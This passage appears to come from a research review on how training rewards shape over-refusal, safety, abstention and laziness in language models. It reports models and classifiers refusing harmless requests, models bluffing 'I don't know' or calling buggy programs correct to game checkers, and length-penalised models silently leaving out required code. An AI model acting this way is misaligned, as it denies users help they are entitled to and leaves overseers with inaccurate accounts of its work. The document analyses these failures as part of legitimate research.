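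Answer safety levelled off early, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. Kim and Kumar explain that safe answers were much easier to learn, so the reasoning term came to dominate. Group-relative training makes this worse. Suppose four sampled answers are all perfectly safe, and their reasoning scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The safety term is the same for all four, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the small differences in reasoning scores, giving advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training therefore keeps pushing strongly towards harmful reasoning even though the answers can't get any safer.

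The runaway change on harmful prompts also made the model worse on harmless ones. Its reasoning became more harmful, its answers became less helpful, and over-refusal increased. A single model handles both kinds of prompt under one KL penalty, so they share one KL budget, which Kim and Kumar believe the runaway change used up. Their training curves clearly show the spillover, but this explanation is less certain. They set the KL penalty's coefficient to only 0.001, and changes to model weights used for both kinds of prompt could have caused the same damage without a tight budget. Kim and Kumar also added the runaway term themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary safety training harms performance on harmless prompts in this way.

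They first tried skipping samples whose answers were already as safe as possible. The reasoning then became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted, because safe reasoning and safe answers were correlated in the starting model. They succeeded by giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards and calculating a separate advantage for each, so that the reward for harmful reasoning affects only the reasoning tokens and the reward for safety affects only the answer tokens. They called the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way SEAR.

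Kim and Kumar compared models by combining the share of attacks each model resisted with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered. In another test, they replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text and scored the safety of what followed.

| Reward | Combined score | Safety after harmful start, ClearHarm | Safety after harmful start, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
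| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| One total for every token | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer safety only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |

A TARS model with 7 billion parameters had a combined score of 0.909, so SEAR did slightly better at about a fifth of the size. However, the combined score is a quadratic mean, which rates uneven results above even ones with the same average. A model that resists every attack and answers 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, while a model that manages 90% on each gets 0.900. An improvement of 0.02 or 0.04 could therefore come largely from safety. Oddly, the single total beat the ordinary safety reward, even though it was expected to make over-refusal worse. Either it increased refusals of harmless prompts only modestly, or the combined score hides the increase.

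### Is the trade-off forced?

If improving safety always increased over-refusal, models that refuse more harmless prompts should comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for this pattern in 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them several generations old. They ran the models on four benchmarks, collected over 7.1 million responses, and had two AI judges label each as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results.

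| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Over-refusal ranged from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.70% for Airavata, an Indian model that also did badly on harmful prompts. Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and failures on harmful prompts was −0.032, practically zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are independent, and that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to how it responds to harmful prompts.

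That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers to harmful ones. With 20 models, this could still be chance. The judges also agreed much less on unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.356) than on refusals (0.990), and noisy labels tend to hide real relationships.

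Differences between models can also reflect both how well each one distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones and where it draws the line for refusing. A model that distinguishes them better can do better on both safety and over-refusal, as Qwen-2.5-7B does compared with Llama-3-8B. But for a model with a given ability to tell them apart, moving the line to reduce either unsafe answers or needless refusals increases the other, as Kim, Tajwar and colleagues found when they changed the mix of prompts. A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal, but doing so without losing safety requires a model that is better at recognizing which prompts are harmful.

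Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that training after the initial text-prediction stage matters more than a model's architecture or size, because model families behaved consistently across generations. That consistency looks doubtful, since in their own results on OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from 11.12% in Llama-3-8B to 3.67% in Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.30% to 0.46%.

### Safe completions

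The methods described so far train a model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI has tried to make that choice less important. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts with two prompts about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. Both ask for the same details, but one reads like an engineering problem and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the first in full and rejected the second in one sentence. Relying on the wording made o3 too permissive with the first prompt and possibly too strict with the second.

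Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the content of the answer. One reward model gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h · s

An assistant can help directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. A hard refusal, which gives no explanation, is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it receives almost no reward. An answer that clearly violates the policy receives no reward, however useful it is.

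Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and a chance q of being a clear violation, while a cautious partial answer has h = 0.6 and is always safe. The full answer earns 1 − q on average, so the model should give it when q is below 40% and give the partial answer otherwise. A hard refusal never earns the most. A harmless request to which the model assigns a 50% chance of a violation will now get a partial answer, which is more useful than a refusal but may still be under-service.

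OpenAI tested the method on two models similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. The new training made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on the rest. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones. Some of the large gain comes from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1, safety information scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. The method made the least difference on benign prompts, which are the ones that over-refusal concerns.

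Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. In a separate comparison of GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Yuan and colleagues note that those two models also differ in many other ways. They also report one small regression in the controlled experiment, on malicious requests for help with illicit activities, but think the extra failures were probably mild.

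The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, claims that safe completions prevent harmful output less effectively than the earlier refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). An account on pslhub says the group gave 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o, including some about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 of the prompts and GPT-4o to 52. A difference of 11 could be chance, and the two models differ in much more than their safety training. Still, the examples are hard to dismiss. For instance, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, which GPT-4o had declined to write. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory responses to users in distress by 65–80%, by the company's own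 measure.

Partial answers may also be too cautious. OpenAI says in its announcement that the training encourages models to be more conservative about potentially unsafe content even when they comply. Models probably apply some of that caution to harmless requests, and a test that counts only refusals would miss it. Models also don't reliably produce good partial answers. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read both images and text, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions more often than any other family, but at an average rate of only 7.9%.

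Other researchers try to improve the refusals without changing which requests are refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers models towards explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives. Such soft refusals are better for the user than hard ones, but a polite explanation does not help someone whose request was harmless. A later section describes how a length penalty can make hard refusals more common.

### Refusals that come from a filter

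A user who receives a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from the model or from a safety filter. These filters are usually classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier caused the refusal, changing the assistant's reward may have no effect.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier detects such a query, the system falls back to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Because the change was to the classifier, the classifier must have caused most of those fallbacks.

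Independent tests from before the update show how broad the block was. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records 1,945 refused items. On RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases, only six responses got through. Three other models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, refused nothing and put the correct diagnosis first 20.9% to 27.7% of the time. On another medical benchmark, 39 of 305 blocked responses already contained substantial clinical reasoning when the filter stopped them.

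The tests also contradict Anthropic's release documentation, which said that flagged queries go to Opus 4.8. None of the 1,945 refused items received an answer from another model. However, the tests used the API, the interface for programmers, while Anthropic's 85% figure covers its product surfaces, and the two may handle blocked requests differently. The difference matters to users because a fallback model would give them a weaker answer instead of none.

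Filters can also react to text that the user never wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well 20 models simulate text-based environments, filters blocked 80% of the items given to Fable 5 and 41% of those given to the newer Opus 5.5. Nearly all the notices cited restrictions on cyber content. All 3,696 blocks occurred across four Claude models, so counting them as wrong answers would have mixed the effects of Anthropic's filters with the models' abilities.

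It isn't always possible to tell whether a model's training or a filter caused a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology research prompts, which could reflect either or both. Both can also affect a single conversation. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a writer asked Fable 5 about alien biology for a story. The system switched to Opus 4.8, which then answered a much narrower question than the one he had asked. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help him with a story about aliens and religion but agreed when he repeated the same prompts in a new chat. The most likely explanation is random variation in the model's own answers.

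### When some over-refusal is worth its cost

Anthropic defends its broad biology filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Dangerous and beneficial work can also look alike. For example, researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The filter therefore includes a safety margin, so it blocks requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

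The pay-off rule supports such a margin if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. More than 99% of its blocks are mistakes, but the filter is still worthwhile if preventing one dangerous answer is worth more than about 101 harmless answers. Preventing help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, whereas no plausible harm from answering a question about ending a Python process would justify such a filter.

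The calculation assumes that blocking a request prevents the harm. A determined attacker may rephrase it or find the information elsewhere, while a doctor with an unusual patient may go without an answer. The calculation also gives every blocked answer the same value, though a diagnosis can matter far more than help with homework. Fallbacks make mistakes less harmful when they work. Anthropic is also opening separate access for verified life scientists, with more permissive safeguards. A suspicious-looking request from a verified user is much less likely to be dangerous, so the same concern about catastrophic misuse justifies fewer refusals.

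## Rewards for saying "I don't know"

The usual outcome reward for maths problems is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores less than "I don't know". Group-relative training makes abstention less likely whenever one of the sampled answers is right, because "I don't know" then scores below the group's average, just as a wrong answer does. If none is right, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing, so this reward never directly makes abstention more common.

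Kalai and colleagues blamed this kind of grading for confident falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and other work from 2025 is consistent with that explanation. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Song, Shi and Zhao found that reinforcement fine-tuning made models less likely to decline maths problems that had no answer. The reward alone doesn't explain this, because a guess and an abstention both earn zero on such problems. The models probably carried over a habit of answering from the problems that did have answers. When Song and colleagues added unsolvable problems to the training and rewarded declining only on those, the models began to decline such problems again.

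### Telling a model what errors cost

If a model guesses because its training never penalised errors, telling it about a penalty might be enough to make it more careful. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports a test of this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set a score of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximise its expected score. A control prompt allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no points.

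At a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the models were right 85–96% of the time. Even at 96%, answering every question loses about 3 points per question on average, while declining every question loses none. Yet the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. On MedQA, a medical exam with 1,273 questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%.

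The models responded to the penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.91% without a penalty to 20.76% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. These results make the paper's conclusion that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none too strong. Overconfidence could also explain why a model rarely abstains on an easy test, because a model that wrongly believes it is 99.5% sure of every answer is following the instruction when it answers. But in at least one case, a model ignored its own assessment. Given an ambiguous salary problem and a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

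### Training with a penalty for errors

Reinforced Hesitation, the training method in the same paper, puts the penalty into the reward. It follows the pay-off rule from the background section, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, varying only λ. They then sampled 16 answers to each of 2,538 problems.

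| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

With the plain outcome reward (first row), the model almost never declined to answer, although the prompt allowed it to. With a penalty of λ = 1, errors fell by nearly half and right answers fell by less than one point, so most of the abstentions replaced mistakes.

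The trade-off is much worse at the other end of the table, where the model lost 7.6 right answers for each error it avoided as λ rose from 5 to 10. That is still a gain under a reward that counts an error as ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but a loss for a user who thinks an error is only five times as bad. Compared with the model trained at λ = 0, the one trained at λ = 10 abstained on 34 more problems in every hundred and got 26 fewer right, so roughly three quarters of the additional abstentions replaced right answers.

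Harsh penalties can also make a model decline more often than its reward justifies. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. At λ = 10, the model went through a phase of declining 97% of the easy puzzles before it recovered. At λ = 20, it ended up declining every puzzle, which earns 0. Training at λ = 20 missed a much better policy. The model trained at λ = 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, so it would have averaged 0.559 under the λ = 20 reward. The collapse at λ = 20 resembles the one that Che and colleagues describe.

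Asking again often produces a correct answer, which is another sign of under-service. The puzzle model trained at λ = 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles on one try and declined 19.5%. When the researchers repeated the question after each "I don't know", up to 64 tries in all, it solved 92.5% and declined 0.5%. Errors rose from about 3% to 7%. This means that about four fifths of the answers gained by asking again were correct, although some took many attempts.

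The models often justified their abstentions by saying that a puzzle was taking too long. Of the 44 abstentions the researchers classified, 59% cited time or effort and 23% cited difficulty. The setup may explain some of what looks like laziness here, because the models had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the prompt told them to decline if they couldn't finish in time. The penalty for running over the limit was half of λ, so at λ = 10 an unfinished attempt lost 5 points, while giving up lost nothing. In one puzzle that the λ = 0 model always solved, the λ = 10 model declined 72% of the time, and in one of those attempts it stopped one step short of the solution.

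A developer can avoid withholding answers by training the model to state its confidence with each answer. The user, or a program acting for the user, can then choose the confidence below which to discard answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* compares this approach with Reinforced Hesitation on MATH. At a penalty of λ = 1, the two were nearly equal, with 87.3% and 87.6% right. At λ = 10, discarding every answer below 91% stated confidence left only 42.7% right, compared with 62.9% for the model trained at that penalty. The stated confidences were informative but too imprecise for such a high threshold. Even so, a user who sees a discarded answer and its confidence has more information than one who sees only "I don't know".

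### Questions that have no answer

Every problem in those experiments had an answer, so "I don't know" always meant that the model couldn't find it with enough confidence. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) deals with questions that can't be answered from the information given. One example asks for x² + y but never defines y. A good reply should decline to answer and point out that y is missing, so the user can supply it.

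They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model examples to imitate, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was:

answerable question: 1 if right, 0 if wrong, −1 for "I don't know"

unanswerable question: 1.0 for "I don't know" with a correct clarification, 0.3 for "I don't know" without one, 0 otherwise

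The model doesn't know which kind of question it has received. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, a the model's accuracy on answerable questions, and c the reward for declining an unanswerable one. Answering then earns a(1 − u) on average, and declining earns cu − (1 − u). Declining pays if

u/(1 − u) > (1 + a)/c

For a model that gets half the answerable questions right, the right-hand side is 1.5 with a correct clarification and 5 without one. The model should therefore decline when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60% if it can say what is missing, or 83% if it can't.

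The *Abstain-R1* reward does not encourage the model to admit its own ignorance. If a question clearly has an answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model should guess even when it is unlikely to be right. A model trained with this reward could become very good at spotting an undefined variable and still guess at a hard problem instead of admitting that it doesn't know the answer. Reinforced Hesitation instead penalizes a wrong answer by λ and does not penalize declining.

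Liang and colleagues tested several versions of the model on about 2,900 questions of both kinds.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: correct clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
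| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Full training, no penalty for wrongly declining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

On unanswerable questions, the fully trained model did better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which declined 52.2% and gave a correct clarification for 46.5%. Much of the improvement came from the imitation stage. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. Prompting can therefore change how often a model abstains, at least when the examples include a faulty question. The penalty prompts set a different task, because they required the model to estimate its own chance of error.

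### Declining questions that do have answers

Liang and colleagues say that their training preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does relative to the original model. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points, while wrongful abstention (declining an answerable question) was already high and rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. But the version trained without unanswerable questions almost never declined answerable ones, and it was 10 points more accurate than the fully trained model. If the two models are otherwise equally able, about half of the fully trained model's wrongful abstentions deprived the user of a right answer, and it would have answered the rest incorrectly.

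The clearest evidence that the reward affects this spill-over comes from changing the penalty for wrongly declining. Abstention on answerable questions was 36.2% without the penalty and 20.4% with a penalty of 1. This fits the arithmetic, since removing the penalty changes the condition for declining to u/(1 − u) > a/c. For a model that is right half the time and can give a correct clarification, the probability that a question is unanswerable must then exceed 33% instead of 60%. Since 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a question needed to seem only slightly more likely than average to be unanswerable to pass that threshold.

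The spill-over was larger in an experiment on retrieval, in which a model answers from documents supplied by a search system. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer if the documents contained enough evidence and otherwise to return a fixed "no result" message. They made an unanswerable version of every training question by replacing the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. The main reward was +φ for a correct response and −φ for an incorrect one, where φ grew during training. Declining an unanswerable question counted as correct.

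This reward treats a wrongful abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad, so φ cancels out, and declining earns more reward on average when u/(1 − u) > a. For a model that is right half the time, u must again exceed 33%. One version of the training combined this reward with rewards for format and general quality. The other also rewarded relevance. A ranking model scored the assistant's reasoning against the question, and the assistant earned extra reward if its reasoning scored higher than the best single document. The table shows how often each version declined even though the documents contained all the necessary evidence.

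| Question set | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA (used in training) | 7.5% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| BioASQ | 12.3% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| PubMedQA | 10.8% | 40.6% | 31.6% |
| StrategyQA | 9.2% | 64.2% | 54.6% |
| Average | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |

Wrongful abstention barely rose on BeerQA, the set used in training. It rose much more on the other sets, especially StrategyQA, whose questions often need reasoning steps that the documents don't spell out. The model seems to have learned a standard for "enough evidence" that suited BeerQA but was too strict elsewhere. A developer who tested only on questions like those in training would have missed most of the problem. When the researchers mixed irrelevant documents in with the relevant ones, the average rate of wrongful abstention rose to 46.9% without the relevance reward and 36.3% with it.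 On StrategyQA, the rates reached 92.1% and 85.6%.

When the evidence was missing, the model correctly abstained 90.3% of the time with the relevance reward, up from 62.7%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from about 43% to 54%, although it declined more of them. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the scoring accepted only answers inside special tags. Before training, the model scored 35% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, even though it declined only 9% of them. Rajapakse and de Rijke regard the extra caution as an intentional trade-off for fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer may do more harm than a missing one.

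### Claiming ignorance as a bluff

A checker that compares answers with the known solution can't tell whether a model that says "I don't know" really doesn't know, so the model gets the same reward for saying it either way. Bottman and Oblomkov study this as one case of a general problem, in which a model receives a reward of b for a claim that nobody checks and r for an attempt that passes a check. If attempts succeed with probability p, bluffing gets more reward on average when b is greater than pr.

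Adding λ to every reward makes the +1, 0 and −λ scheme fit this description without changing the differences between the rewards. "I don't know" then always earns λ, a right answer earns 1 + λ, and a wrong one earns 0. Answering has the higher expected reward if λ is below p/(1 − p). This is the earlier rule for when to answer, but p is now the model's average success rate across all the training questions. If training teaches a general habit of answering or declining, this average can determine whether the model answers even easy questions that it would get right.

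Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on grade-school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The critical penalty for a model with that accuracy is about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of roughly 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the critical value, it kept answering.

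They explain the survival of runs like this as a race between getting better at answering and giving up on it. While "I don't know" earns more on average, the model answers less often, but its remaining answers become more accurate with practice. If p rises far enough before the model stops trying, answering earns more on average again. They tested this explanation on a logic task, where the model could either claim without proof that a conclusion followed or show by a checkable method that it didn't. As a control, they used a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random. Its average reward matched the real checker's at the start but didn't rise as the attempts improved. With rewards 5% below the threshold, the model recovered in all four runs with the real checker and collapsed into bluffing in all four with the lottery. They ran no lottery for abstention, so the evidence for the race is indirect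 there.

The same arithmetic applies when a model skips the work of looking for an error. In a programming experiment, a model could get a reward for calling a program correct without any check, but got one for calling it buggy only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter coding model identified 66% of the buggy programs and 80% of the correct ones. With rewards just below the threshold, it identified none of the buggy programs after 100 steps. Raising the reward for finding bugs helped, but raising it too far made the model worse at recognising correct programs. At twice the threshold, it identified 74% of the buggy programs and 79% of the correct ones. At three times the threshold, it identified 93% of the buggy programs but only 45% of the correct ones.

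A collapsed model's activations may still contain a distinction that it no longer shows in its answers. Before training on the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one conclusion that followed from the rules and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. This makes a simple loss of ability less likely, though it doesn't prove that the models could still write out a valid demonstration.

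Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for successful attempts at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way gave the honest verdict 78–82% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20–47% for models trained with the smaller reward from the start. For abstention, the equivalent would be a small penalty for errors early in training and a larger one later, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on the logic task.

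## Length penalties and shorter, less complete work

Developers penalise length because generating tokens costs money and takes time. Long answers keep users waiting, take up server memory and slow down training, in which the model writes several answers to each of thousands of prompts. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, note that models trained with outcome rewards tend to reason at greater length as training goes on. Some of that reasoning helps, but some only repeats or rechecks earlier steps.

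A length penalty can cut repetition without making the answer worse. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two friends who need $200, have earned $83 and $91, and want to know how much more they need. One model used 265 tokens and worked through the sum twice, first in its reasoning and then in its answer. After training with a length penalty, it used 54 tokens and did the sum once. The penalty becomes a problem when the model saves tokens by leaving out work the user needed.

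Some reward models also affect length by scoring longer answers higher, as the next section explains, and an operator can set a word limit in the system prompt, as in the later dispute over Claude Code. Unlike a word limit, a length penalty changes the model's behavior through training, and that change may extend to tasks that the training never covered.

### A penalty on long correct answers

Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) introduced a widely copied formula:

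reward = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

z = (length − μ)/s

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers. σ is the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

With α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.80 if it is of average length, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. Suppose a model can either work carefully and write an answer one standard deviation longer than average, or take a shortcut and write one that is one standard deviation shorter. The shortcut earns more on average unless it lowers accuracy by more than about a fifth. If careful work is right 90% of the time, the shortcut only has to be right more than about 71% of the time.

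A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is, and at this α a correct one earns at least 0.6, so a short wrong answer never earns more than a long correct one. But among answers that pass the check, leaving out work the check doesn't test earns a higher reward because it makes the answer shorter, as with the script without a log in the earlier example.

The penalty also depends on how an answer's length compares with that of other correct answers. The shortest correct answer has the same reward advantage over the longest whether they range from 100 to 110 tokens or from 1,000 to 1,100. The pressure to shorten therefore continues, however short the correct answers already are, as long as they differ in length.

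### Side effects in a small model

In early 2026, two researchers used this formula to look for side effects in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 2,400 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). They trained the main version for 100 steps at α = 0.4, and a more compressed version for a further 60 steps at α = 0.6. At its shortest, the model's output was about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, held steady, but they tried each problem only once per checkpoint, so they could have missed a drop of several points.

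Researchers examined two tasks closely for signs of laziness. In the first, the model had to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one, "independant". The original model recited and checked each word, and was right 94% of the time. The version trained with a length penalty of α = 0.4 was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it instead went through the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording.

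With 100 runs for each model, a gap of ten points is about 2.3 standard errors, which would arise by chance roughly one time in fifty. The researchers also compared the penalised model with the model before any of this training, not with a version trained for the same 100 steps without a penalty, so the comparison can't show whether the maths training alone made the model less careful. When they told the penalised model to go step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it could still do the careful work but no longer did it by default.

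The second task came from Aider's refactoring benchmark, in which the model moves a function out of its class and returns the complete code. On two of the programs, the most compressed version succeeded much less often. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the moved function had been, leaving out the functions after that point, which needed no changes.

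The researchers then reordered the code so that the model had to edit one of the later functions to call the new one, and performance recovered completely. The model had skipped functions it only had to copy, but it kept writing when a later one needed an edit. The researchers consider the omission a mild form of laziness because the model did the essential part of the task. But the prompt had asked for the full working code, and a programmer who pasted the answer over the old file would delete several functions. An AI judge that read the model's reasoning found no sign of the decision to leave them out.

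The penalty also affected refusals, even though the training covered only maths. The researchers gave 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception to three models: Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Hard refusals became more common in all three, by about 5, 3 and 8 percentage points respectively, judging by the reported significance figures. Soft refusals fell, while the share of prompts that the models complied with rose or fell only slightly, depending on the model. The models therefore declined about as often as before but gave reasons less often. Many of these requests deserve a refusal, so this isn't evidence of over-refusal, but a user with a legitimate purpose gets less help from a refusal without reasons.

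The researchers found almost no difference in ordinary conversation between two versions of Qwen3-4B, both trained for 100 steps but only one with the penalty. An AI judge compared their answers to 100 real user prompts, checking for invented facts, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. Unlike the spelling test, this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, but a sample of that size could easily miss a fault that appears in one or two answers in a hundred.

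The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The more a model had shortened its reasoning, the more often that reasoning included an acknowledgement of relying on the hint, although the researchers had initially worried that shorter reasoning would hide more. Arora and Zanette had found the opposite by searching for keywords, a method that counts any mention of the hint, even one the model then dismisses. The researchers couldn't explain the increase. In the most heavily penalised model, about 59% of it remained after they adjusted for shorter answers being more likely to include such an acknowledgement to begin with.

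All three models are small, and the laziness tests covered only one text and two programs. The results are good evidence that the effects of a length penalty on maths can spread to other work, but we can't reliably infer from them how often this happens in a commercial assistant.

### Length collapse

A badly designed penalty can make a model stop reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this length collapse in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and tested it on five benchmarks. With a plain outcome reward, it averaged 697 tokens and got 15.9% of the questions right. When they added a length reward that follows a cosine curve, it averaged 9 tokens and got 9.5% right.

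A nine-token response has room only for an answer. More than half of the collapsed model's remaining accuracy came from GPQA, which has four options per question. It scored 25.8% there, about the same as random guessing. On MATH-500, which is not multiple choice, its accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%.

Another length reward, from the developers of the model Kimi k1.5, helps to explain why guessing can win. It adds a length term to the outcome reward:

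correct answer: 1 + λ

wrong answer: min(0, λ)

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

A correct answer earns 1.5 if it is the shortest in the group and 0.5 if it is the longest. If the Llama results are a rough guide to what the model can do, a bare guess is right 9.5% of the time and full reasoning is right 15.9% of the time. When the guess is the shortest answer and the reasoning is the longest, correct answers contribute an average of about 0.14 per guess and 0.08 per fully reasoned answer. Weaker models lose less accuracy by guessing.

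The term for wrong answers also pushes the model toward shorter answers. Suppose the model fails a hard question four times, in 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens. The first three attempts earn 0 and the last earns −0.5. After group-relative training subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the three shorter failures have an advantage of +0.58 each and the longest has −1.73. The model learns to give shorter wrong answers but learns nothing about solving the problem. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, all four attempts would earn 0, so the group would have no effect. With the Kimi reward, Llama's answers fell to 97 tokens and its accuracy to 13.3%.

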